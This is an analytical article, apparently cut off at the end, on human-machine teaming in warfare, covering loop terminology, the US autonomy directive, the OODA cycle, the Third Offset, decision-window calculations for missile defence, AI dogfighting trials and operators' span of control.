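# Human-machine teaming in combat and the pressure from opponents' autonomous weapons

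## What human-machine teaming means and how it became defence strategy

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a combat task, each doing part of the work and adjusting to the other. Examples include a helicopter crew that sends an uncrewed aircraft ahead to find targets, and a drone pilot who marks a vehicle on a screen and leaves the last part of the flight to software. Armed forces want such teams because machines process large amounts of data quickly, while people cope better with situations that depend on context. But a person needs time to look at a picture, think and approve an attack, and an opponent may have given that step to a machine. Much of the military argument over autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on, concerns what happens when a force that requires human approval meets one that doesn't.

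In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from the British defence institute RUSI and the American non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) describe teaming as a feedback loop that changes how both partners behave. In their example, operators' orders limit what an uncrewed aircraft may do in contested airspace, the aircraft classifies the objects it finds, and its reports change what the operators do next. An artillery piece does not form such a loop with its crew, because they can predict what it will do and it produces no information they must take into account. Kaushal and colleagues use "collaboration" for mental work such as planning and "teaming" for tasks in the physical world, although advanced systems mix the two. They distinguish both from full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system. The distinction is not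 strict, because they add that teams need some machine autonomy to be effective when time is short, and that building teams can be a stepping stone towards more autonomy.

### One drone, three arrangements

An engagement is one use of force against a target, and it has five steps: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess. In an invented example, a small armed drone is searching a road for tanks, and its camera picks up a shape (detect). Software or a person works out that the shape is a tank and not a tractor (identify), then software or a person decides whether to attack it (decide). The drone dives at the tank (fire), and a second drone films the result (assess). The usual labels for human control depend on whether a person or software makes the decision, and on whether anyone can still reverse it.

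Human in the loop means that a weapon cannot fire until a person approves the specific target. A drone sends its picture to an operator, circles, and attacks only after she says yes. If jamming cuts the radio link before she answers, the drone does not attack. Software can still steer the drone once a person has chosen the target. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, a former Pentagon official who has spent time with Ukrainian frontline units, describes how this works. The pilot taps a target on the drone's live feed, a box locks around it, and an onboard algorithm steers the drone into it. Ukrainian units want this capability, called terminal guidance, because they lose thousands of drones to jamming. It still counts as human in the loop because the pilot chose the target.

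Human on the loop means that the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The drone on the road now identifies the tank, shows the operator that it is about to attack, and dives unless she intervenes. If she is distracted, the attack goes ahead, which it would not have done when it needed her approval. Designers can make the drone break off whenever it loses its link, but then jamming protects the tank again.

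"Human out of the loop" means that the weapon selects and attacks targets with no person able to intervene in time. The operator gives the drone a stretch of road to search, a description of what counts as a target and a time limit, and it attacks whatever matches. People still choose the place, the hour and the kind of target, but they do so before anyone has seen the particular tank it attacks. If the drone's dive lasts two seconds and the operator needs five to understand the picture, she can't use a stop button in time and is out of the loop, whatever the drone's makers call the arrangement.

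### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The glossary of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target and uses none of the loop phrases. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its designers intend to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Autonomous weapons include an operator-supervised kind, designed so that a person can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. In American usage, the on-the-loop drone is therefore an autonomous weapon even though someone is watching it, and only the in-the-loop drone is semi-autonomous.

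The core of this wording dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change barely affects the meaning. There was no agreed definition outside the United States, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the 2012 version as widely used in the international debate.

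The directive's categories do not match the loop terms exactly. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, so an operator who approves one column of vehicles has selected every vehicle in it. A model of tank does not count as a group. A drone ordered to attack that column is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous. The directive also counts some homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification of these missiles thus depends partly on how crews use them, and an inspector could not determine it from the hardware.

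Autonomy therefore describes a function rather than a whole machine. The directive lists jobs that software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, prioritising selected targets, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon to its target. A drone can do all of these and remain semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the target. The directive does not cover an unarmed drone, even one that flies itself across a continent. Some weapons have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and switching between them may require only a change of setting. A useful answer to whether a drone is autonomous has to specify the function and the mode.

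### Boyd's cycle and the case for speed

The belief that a slow "decide" step loses fights comes in large part from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who flew at the end of the Korean War and then taught air combat. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), records that Boyd had a standing 40-dollar bet that he could outmanoeuvre any pilot within 40 seconds, and that he never lost it. After retiring in 1975, Boyd developed his knowledge of dogfights into a general theory of conflict, which he presented in briefings that grew to about fifteen hours.

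Boyd's theory centres on a cycle of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act, usually shortened to OODA. A fighter takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, picks a response and carries it out. The response changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In the drone example, detecting is observation, identifying is a large part of orientation, and assessing the result is the first observation of the next cycle. Boyd concluded in one of his charts, reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm" than the adversary.

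Suppose one side completes a decision cycle in ten seconds and the other in thirty. By the time the slower side acts on what it observed, its opponent has already acted twice, so its move answers a situation that no longer exists. While it observes and decides again, the opponent acts again. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* calls this turning inside the opponent's decision cycle. The faster side takes the initiative, leaving the slower one to react. The paper also traces the US military's current plans for linking the sensors and weapons of all its services back to Boyd's cycle.

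Boyd got the idea from duels between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 jets over Korea, the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 and the German campaign of 1940. The side he saw as quicker won each time, so these cases can suggest his claim but cannot test it. The theory also remained imprecise for a long time. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was talking about operating inside an opponent's loop by the mid-1970s, but he still described the stages as a straight line as late as 1989 and sketched the loop only in the 1990s. The popular version tends to leave out the orientation stage, although a side that acts quickly on a wrong picture of the battlefield will make its mistake sooner.

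### The Third Offset Strategy

Teaming became central to Pentagon planning largely through Robert Work, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2014. Work was looking for an "offset". In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015), he explained that the United States tries to cancel a great power's strengths by combining better technology with new organisations and new ways of fighting, rather than matching it tank for tank or ship for ship.

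It had done so twice before. In the 1950s battlefield nuclear weapons made up for the Soviets' greater numbers along the inner German border. The threat to use them had lost its force by the 1970s, because the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic nuclear weapons and using even a small nuclear weapon risked a general nuclear war. A Pentagon research programme begun in 1973 pointed to the replacement, conventional weapons guided so precisely that they hardly ever missed. An American demonstration of the technology in 1977 shook Soviet planners. Within five years, by Work's account, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could stop an advance as well as tactical nuclear ones.

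By 2014 this second lead was shrinking too. China and Russia were approaching parity, the ability to fire guided weapons in salvos about as dense, accurate and long-ranged as American ones. Grant, then Work's special assistant, told Manea that parity alarmed them because a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would be fought far from the United States and close to the opponent's home, where the opponent could mass forces. With fewer troops and no better weapons, the United States would need another advantage.

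Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset in November 2014, and during 2015 Work settled what it would consist of. He told an audience at RUSI in London that September that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", according to Defense News' *Human Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015). On 7 November, in the conversation that the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcribes, he called this "the big idea" and gave it five parts:

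- learning machines, for jobs that need a faster response than a person can give, such as defence against cyber attack or incoming missiles;
- human-machine collaboration, where a computer helps a person to decide, as the F-35 fighter does by merging its sensor data into one picture inside the pilot's helmet;
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for infantry;
- human-machine combat teaming, where crewed and uncrewed systems operate together, as the Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone already did;
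- autonomous weapons.

The vocabulary was inconsistent. In his December remarks, Work described the weapons under the last item as "semi-autonomous", then called them "autonomous" a few moments later.

In the same speech, Work gave an example of the parts working together. A force launches seven missiles at a group of ships, and one flies high to observe the ships' defences. It detects something new and reports it over a network, a learning machine proposes a response, and the commander adjusts the next salvo. Machines carry out most stages of Boyd's cycle in this example, but a person still decides. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports Work saying that the strategy would permanently "change the human OODA loop" and that he wanted to speed up human control, not replace it. He told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim was not only to make decisions faster but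 also to produce effects on the battlefield sooner.

Work said in December that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but he made an exception for a force under attack "at machine speeds", which would want a machine to protect it. He pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and does not intercept them. So although the strategy put people at the centre, it already left some of the fastest fights to machines, at least in defence.

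Work hypothesised that authoritarian rivals, which see people as the weak link, would go further and drift towards fully automated systems. His evidence was thin: a remark by Russia's chief of the general staff about a future robotic unit able to fight independently, and the Soviet Union's earlier plans for an automated strike network. The United States bet that capable people working with machines would beat machines working alone.

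Two days after the November forum, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that people also called the approach "centaur warfighting", after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) explained that the term came from chess, where people and computers can play together on one side. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, made the same link. Work's favourite story was that the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Scharre concluded that mixed teams were the best at chess and would be the best in combat too. His claim about chess applied to the game as it stood in 2015, and one tournament is weak support for his prediction about combat.

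Grant says the Third Offset was a way to make a distracted Defense Department compete with China and Russia, not a military strategy. He credits it with helping Project Maven, an early effort to supply troops with AI, and with shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy. He was one of its promoters, so his account of its influence deserves some caution.

Work did not expect the advantage to last. He said the Pentagon had been confident in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could not follow it into advanced electronics, but commercial firms were now leading AI development and everyone would be able to buy the technology. In 2024 Kaushal and colleagues warned more broadly that the West "will not enjoy an obvious, persistent technological advantage" in AI, autonomy or computing. This is their judgement, based on expert workshops and a reading of the literature. If they are right, an edge has to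 come from how forces organise themselves and use technology that their opponents also have. Kaushal and colleagues hope it will come from the American and British habit of trusting junior people to adapt.

That makes the team depend again on human judgement, which takes time. This difficulty is easy to miss in the chess story because players take turns, so an opponent has to wait while the human half of a centaur thinks. In combat, an opponent doesn't have to wait. The Third Offset left open the strategic question of what a force should do when its own people are the slowest part of an engagement and its opponent may not be waiting for human decisions at all.

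## Where human reaction time is too slow

Whether people are the slowest part of an engagement depends on how much time the other parts leave them. A ship under missile attack has a clear deadline: the last moment at which it can launch an interceptor and still destroy the missile at a safe distance. The decision window is the time available for deciding before that deadline:

*decision window = time from detection to the last useful intercept − time for tracking and identification − interceptor's flight time*

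A crew can train to use this time well, but the missile's speed and the ship's equipment determine how much of it there is.

### A missile appears over the horizon

Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, divides a ship's defence against cruise missiles into three functions: detect, control and engage. Detection often starts late, because many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them. The engineering site RF Essentials gives a formula for the distance at which a radar can first see such a missile. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, it simplifies to:

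*radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)*

The factor of 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere bending radar beams slightly towards the Earth. An antenna 25 metres above the sea can therefore detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water at a range of about 30 km.

In an invented example, a ship with this antenna must hit the missile at least 5 km away. Its interceptors fly at 900 metres per second, and its crew and computers need 10 seconds to track and identify a new contact. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, takes about 83 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km line. Tracking and identification take 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight nearly 6, so a person has about 67 seconds to decide. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the person has about 12 seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to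 decide by more than four-fifths, because tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight take as long as before.

| Illustrative ship defence | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 5 km | 82.7 s | 27.6 s |
| Tracking and identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Decision window for one shot | 67 s | 12 s |
| Decision window if there must be time for a second shot | 53 s | none (9 s too late) |

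Twelve seconds is plenty of time to press a button, but it leaves much less margin for an officer who has to hear a report, look at a display and rule out that the contact is a friendly aircraft. Estimates from the defence blog Defencyclopedia (2014) are in line with the example: a ship that detects a low-flying missile at 30 km has 60 to 120 seconds if the missile is subsonic and 20 to 40 if it is supersonic. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take up part of that time.

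An incoming missile gets closer during any delay before the decision. In a textbook calculation by Boord and Hoffman, a missile flying at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer during a ten-second system reaction. Tracking can also take longer near a coast. Ousborne warned that radar reflections from land, combined with sea-skimming missiles, can overburden a ship's sensors there. If tracking took 20 seconds in the example, the person facing the faster missile would have 2 seconds left.

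The last row of the table covers a crew that wants to see whether its first interceptor has hit before it fires another. If checking the result and launching again takes 5 seconds, the first interceptor must meet the slower missile about 8 km out, which shrinks the window from 67 seconds to 53. It must meet the faster missile 14.5 km out, which is impossible even with an instant decision, because the crew would have to launch 9 seconds before the ship finished tracking. The ship can fire two interceptors together instead, which keeps the 12-second window against the faster missile but uses up ammunition twice as fast. If a person must approve the second shot, each second that approval takes leaves 1.3 seconds less for the first decision against the slower missile and 2 seconds less against the faster one, because the first intercept has to happen further away.

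With these numbers, a person who needs 10 seconds to decide can stop missiles flying at up to about 970 metres per second, and a machine that decides instantly raises that limit to about 1,600. Handing the decision to a machine saves the ship only if the missile's speed is between those two. A faster missile hits before the ship can track it and an interceptor can reach it. Some missiles may already be that fast. The blog Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast* quotes a US Navy statement that low-flying missiles can hit as little as 10 seconds after crossing the radar horizon.

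Against such a weapon, a ship needs faster interceptors or earlier warning. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres would detect the 900-metre-per-second missile from about 235 km. If the aircraft passed its data to the ship, and the missile came from at least that far away, the window would grow from 12 seconds to about four minutes. A navy that wants a person to approve each shot can therefore gain some of the time it needs with better sensors, although keeping an aircraft in the air around the clock is expensive. All these figures assume a single missile, and a crew facing several at once would have less time for each.

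### Two minutes aboard the USS Stark

A longer window helps only if the crew knows a missile is coming. In 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter attacked the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to a timeline on the naval history blog Station HYPO, the pilot launched his first Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 km) away, and it took two minutes to arrive. The Exocet was therefore slightly faster than the slow missile in the example.

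The ship's operations room team had missed the Mirage's turn towards them. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant contact on the surface. About a minute before the missile hit, the crew was calling the Mirage by radio, and the officer in charge of the fight gave permission to arm the decoy launchers and put the Phalanx gun on standby. The Phalanx is a last-ditch defence that can also fire automatically. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

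The crew lost most of its two minutes because people misread what they saw and a warning did not reach the person who needed it, so slow reflexes explain little of what happened. A computer that made the firing decision instantly would also have needed the warning. An automatic mode linked directly to a sensor might have saved the ship, but only if someone had already switched it on despite the other ships and aircraft nearby.

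### How the window varies between kinds of fighting

The same subtraction works outside ship defence, where the deadline may be set by a turn, a radar pulse or a target leaving. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements, except those for missile defence, close air combat and software patching.

| Kind of fighting | Time for a decision | What sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
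| Electronic warfare | thousandths of a second | the next change in the opponent's signal |
| Close air combat | about a second | the opponent's next manoeuvre |
| Missile and drone defence | seconds to a minute or so | distance at detection and speed |
| Cyber defence | seconds during a break-in, hours or days for a patch | the attacker's software |
| Planned strike on a fixed target | hours or days | planning and travel |
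| Submarine hunting | hours or days | the search |
| Holding ground | weeks or months | troops and supplies |

In electronic warfare, a jammer sends noise or false echoes on a radar's frequency. If the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and changes frequency after each, the jammer has a thousandth of a second to follow. No person can react that fast, so people choose in advance which responses the jammer may use. Small drones are much slower than missiles, but defenders may spot them late. A guard who notices a drone 2 km away, approaching at 50 metres per second, has 40 seconds before it arrives.

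Human reaction time matters much less in submarine hunting. A submarine that slips away at 10 knots could be anywhere within 37 km two hours later, an area of about 4,300 square kilometres. A commander who takes a minute to approve the next step adds about 300 metres to that radius. Searching the area takes far longer than the approval, so faster decisions would save almost no time. On the ground, holding a captured town also depends less on reaction time than on keeping people or machines there and supplying them with food, fuel and ammunition.

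These categories are only a guide, because one operation can contain both long and short windows. Staff may plan a strike for days and then have two minutes to hit a truck before it drives into a tunnel. A submarine crew that has searched since morning has very little time to react once it hears a torpedo coming.

### The argument from cyber defence

The case for taking people out of a fast decision is easiest to make in cyber defence. When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers start writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and defenders start preparing a patch. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, bases its argument on how quickly the first known exploit appears after publication. It cites averages from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that cybersecurity researchers maintain. The average time fell below a year around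 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections are one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028.

AI tools now find flaws and write patches too, but a person usually reviews each patch before it is installed. If attackers need an hour and the review takes a day, the network is exposed for 23 hours. The piece argues that this review, which seemed prudent in 2020, is in some situations "the step that ensures we lose". It adds that attackers may no longer need people for most of the work, citing Anthropic's description of its model Mythos as able to find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input.

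The trend is striking, but the figures support a narrower conclusion than the piece draws. They measure the time to the first exploit observed anywhere, which may be well before an attacker reaches a particular network. Flaws that nobody exploits have no such time, so the average covers only those that attackers thought worth using. The one-minute figure is extrapolated from a few years of very rapid change. Reviewing a patch is also only part of the delay, since defenders have to test it, install it and sometimes shut down a machine that others depend on. A faulty patch that software installs everywhere at once could cause the same kind of damage as an attack.

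The argument for automated action is stronger when a defender can undo the action. Software can cut a suspicious computer off from the network within a second, and a person can reconnect it ten minutes later if the alarm was false. The Cipher Brief piece recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones and keeping most defence decisions with people. The argument applies less well to weapons, because nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong vehicle.

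### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

The best-known evidence that machines can outfight people when time is short comes from close air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other and then against a human pilot. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The laboratory built practice opponents for the eight teams that took part. The most advanced of these opponents learned by fighting older copies of itself in a simulation that ran faster than real time.

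The winner, a small company called Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, 5–0. The agent scored quick kills at the merge, the moment when two fighters meet and pass. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, before losing. He flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, never fired a shot.

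The agent also had information that no fighter has in combat. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, it received perfect data about its own aircraft and its opponent's, which let it exploit its very precise control. The organisers designed Banger's display to match what the agent knew, but he still had to read it while flying. DeMay and colleagues themselves list the perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features, and Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Fortune also singled out the agent's more accurate aim. The 5–0 score therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from deciding faster and how much from aiming more accurately with perfect data.

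DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI agents into the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In the first flights, the agents fought simulated opponents with a safety pilot on board, and the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulation (DARPA, 2023). During 2023 the team moved to real dogfights against a crewed F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first of their kind. Edwards Air Force Base says the team reached these fights less than a year after installing the first agents, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in total.

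AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights, with encounters at 1,200 miles per hour within half a mile of the other aircraft. At that speed an aircraft covers half a mile in one and a half seconds, which leaves little time for discussion. The safety pilots never had to take over, but the Air Force would not say who won.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He told an audience in Washington that three versions of the AI had fought in about 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that "it was roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. This is the impression of one passenger, who also ran the service promoting the technology. Still, an even fight is very different from the 5–0 score in the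 2020 simulation. The agents, rules and aircraft were all different, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance a machine loses outside a simulator, but it is a good reason not to use the 2020 score as a forecast.

Later tests have moved from dogfighting to other parts of air combat. In late 2025, in the Have Remy project, the X-62A received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI took evasive action. A Lockheed Martin executive told Defense One (2026) that the pilot "didn't have to do anything". The task suits a machine well because the warning is unambiguous, there is very little time to react, and evading a missile kills nobody. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and says that the behaviour learned in simulation carried over well to the real aircraft.

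In April 2026 the X-62A began to address the most artificial feature of AlphaDogfight. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights, manoeuvring into position but not firing. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor on its own aircraft, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. The figures come from the Air Force and from Lockheed Martin, which built the sensor, and Ryan does not say how hard the T-38's pilot tried to get away. The tests show that an agent can fly intercepts using a real sensor, but not that it can win against an opponent who is jamming that sensor.

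Other aircraft can now carry such agents. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, which engineers had converted without changing the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit can take back control with a switch. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters as routine. It described the next step as combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. DARPA's programme manager said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

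Sweden has already flown agents in such scenarios. In May and June 2025, an agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter in long-range combat exercises and "cued the pilot to fire", according to Saab (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that its opponent on the third flight was a real, crewed Gripen D. Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. None of these accounts includes a score against human pilots.

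Centaur's division of labour, in which software handles the flying and a pilot approves shots, suits fights that begin at long range. Two fighters 60 km apart that approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second take 100 seconds to meet. The missile's flight takes up some of that time, but the pilot usually has enough left to approve a shot, which is not the case at half a mile.

### Limits that have nothing to do with reaction time

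Advocates of autonomous aircraft often group slow decisions with other human weaknesses that have different remedies, such as the body's limited tolerance for acceleration. Kendall's flight reached 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, according to Task & Purpose. First Lieutenant James Wang, who sat in the front seat during one of the Have Remy flights, described it to Aerospace America as "extremely nauseating". Designers can let an aircraft turn harder by removing the pilot, and a person on the ground or in another aircraft can still decide whether to fire as long as the radio link holds.

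Fatigue is a problem even when operators have plenty of time to decide. A guard who has watched an empty screen for ten hours may miss the one contact that matters. Shorter shifts help, but they require more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A force that wanted one operator for each of 100 drones, day and night, would therefore need about 420 operators. This illustrative figure excludes leave, illness and casualties, so a real force would need more.

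Those operators also need training, and AI may help with that while leaving the decision to people. After AlphaDogfight, Tim Grayson of DARPA imagined a skilled pilot who could switch aircraft types without long retraining, because software would do the flying and tactical manoeuvres. The pilot would contribute judgement about the battle, which carries over between aircraft. Grayson quoted a former commander who wanted to spend less time "training fingers and more time training brains", Aviation Week reported.

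### When the person sets the pace

The Cipher Brief piece argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting in Boyd's cycle almost to zero, but that with a person at the "decide" step "the cycle runs at human speed". An opponent with no person at that step would then be faster by orders of magnitude.

Human reaction time is too slow when the decision takes longer than the other steps and nothing useful can happen until someone has made it. A jammer that needed approval after every pulse would be useless, and so would a dogfighting aircraft that needed approval before each turn, although a person could still decide beforehand whether the aircraft should fight at all. In the ship example, a crew that needs 20 seconds loses the ship to the faster missile, while an automatic system with the same radar and interceptors saves it.

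In slower engagements, human decisions add little to the total time, because most of it goes to observing and travelling, which software can't eliminate. A radar can't see through the curve of the Earth, and a search aircraft has to fly to the place it is searching. Suppose that a unit takes 10 minutes to find and identify a parked rocket launcher, 1 minute to approve an attack, 30 minutes to fly a drone there and 5 minutes to check the result. Removing the approval would shorten the 46-minute engagement by about 2 per cent. The unit could save the same minute and keep human approval by launching the drone first and approving the attack during the flight.

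Supply can matter even more. A ship that has fired all its interceptors must reload, perhaps in a distant port, so its next engagement may be days away however fast its computers are. Delays at the "decide" step may also come from the organisation rather than from how fast people think. If a request waits three hours because four offices have to sign it, a commander can save most of that time by authorising one of them to approve it alone.

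The Cipher Brief piece is more convincing about the direction of change. If software finds the same rocket launcher in 10 seconds, approval still takes 1 minute, a missile arrives in 2 minutes and a drone overhead confirms the hit in another 10 seconds, the engagement lasts 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The person now accounts for 30 per cent of that time.

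## Which tasks people and machines do better together

As software shortens the other steps of an engagement, the minute a person spends on approval gets harder to justify unless that person contributes something the software lacks. Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research institute RAND, describes the usual division of labour in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*. Machines are often better at searching and remembering huge amounts of data, repeating work accurately, and reacting quickly. People are often better at tasks that depend on context or on knowledge nobody has written down. In Ryseff's example, an AI finds a battalion of enemy vehicles in a set of images but doesn't understand why the vehicles are there or what their commander is probably trying to do.

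Some of that context is legal. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, and on civilians unless they are taking part in the fighting. Software that recognises rifles can't tell whether either rule applies, since a man holding a rifle may be about to fire it or about to put it down. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, reply that the context often makes the legal question easy, because every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft in a particular area may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. Their reply works well for the open sea but much less well for a village, where civilians and surrendering soldiers can be hard to tell from fighters by appearance.

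Sparrow and Henschke also point to people's physical advantage over robots, which still struggle to move through mud, snow and rubble, climb stairs, and handle objects of many shapes. Armies need people to haul and load ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, and navies need them to service engines. A complete division of labour therefore includes some people deciding what the force should do and others doing physical work that machines can't.

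### What judgement involves in a firefight

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how human judgement failed in a battle, though advocates of human control often treat its value as obvious. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of Rangers, who are elite American infantry, was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The force had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 feet to 10,000. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

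Ramos, though exhausted, had to judge how far to trust each report, whether the reports together were enough, and whether he could wait for another. Immediately afterwards, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He still wants a person to make such decisions. He argues that in a street fight, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that soldiers work out which from behaviour and social cues that software can't interpret. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

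The person in Ramos's story was wrong, so the story doesn't show that people judge better than machines. But a machine with the same three reports and the authority to fire would probably have fired too. A machine helps a commander in that position most by supplying information he lacks. Ramos thinks that an AI combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but because the reports he had all agreed, it would have needed extra information, such as the exact position of every friendly patrol.

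### How many machines one person can direct

Human judgement is also scarce. Few armies could give every drone an operator of its own, so planners want one person to direct several machines. The number that one person can direct effectively is the span of control, and the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple formula for it:

*vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can work alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention*

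Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs an operator for 15. While it searches, she can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, so the formula gives 75 / 15 = 5 drones per operator. In combat the drones find more things that need a decision, and each can perhaps work alone for only 15 seconds. The formula then gives 30 / 15 = 2, so a ratio that works on a quiet patrol can fail in a battle. Keeping 100 drones in the air around the clock takes 84 operators at five drones each and 210 at two, assuming 4.2 people per post as before.

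Even two drones is an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time and that the operator loses no time in switching between drones. If she needs 5 seconds to remember what a drone was doing, each request takes 20 seconds instead of 15. In combat, the result then falls to 1.75, so she can handle only one drone properly. Requests may also arrive together. If five drones reach a column of tanks at the same moment, the last waits a minute for her attention, even without any switching time.

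Software can improve the ratio by letting each drone work alone for longer or by reducing the time it needs a person's attention. If the software identifies the target and presents a clear picture, the operator needs 5 seconds instead of 15. She can then control four drones in combat instead of two, but only because she has less time to look at each target.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters, make this problem harder because the person directing them may already be busy. Anduril and General Atomics have each built one. If a pilot spends half her time flying her own jet and watching for threats, the spans of five and two in the example shrink to two and one. Ryseff notes that wargamers often used these aircraft as decoys, jammers, and "active emitters", which give away their own position by transmitting. These roles suit a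 busy pilot because she can decide where a decoy goes or when a jammer starts, leave the flying to software, and accept the loss of the aircraft.

A pilot has more to do when a companion aircraft is armed, because under the Pentagon's directive the aircraft counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its targets. If software cues the pilot to fire, as it did in the Swedish Gripen trials, a pilot with two armed companions could receive cues from both of them and from her own aircraft at once.

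### The DASH experiments

Battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets across a whole battle, face this overload on a larger scale. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools with them in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies and a military coding team build tools for one part of the job, and battle managers try them in simulated combat.

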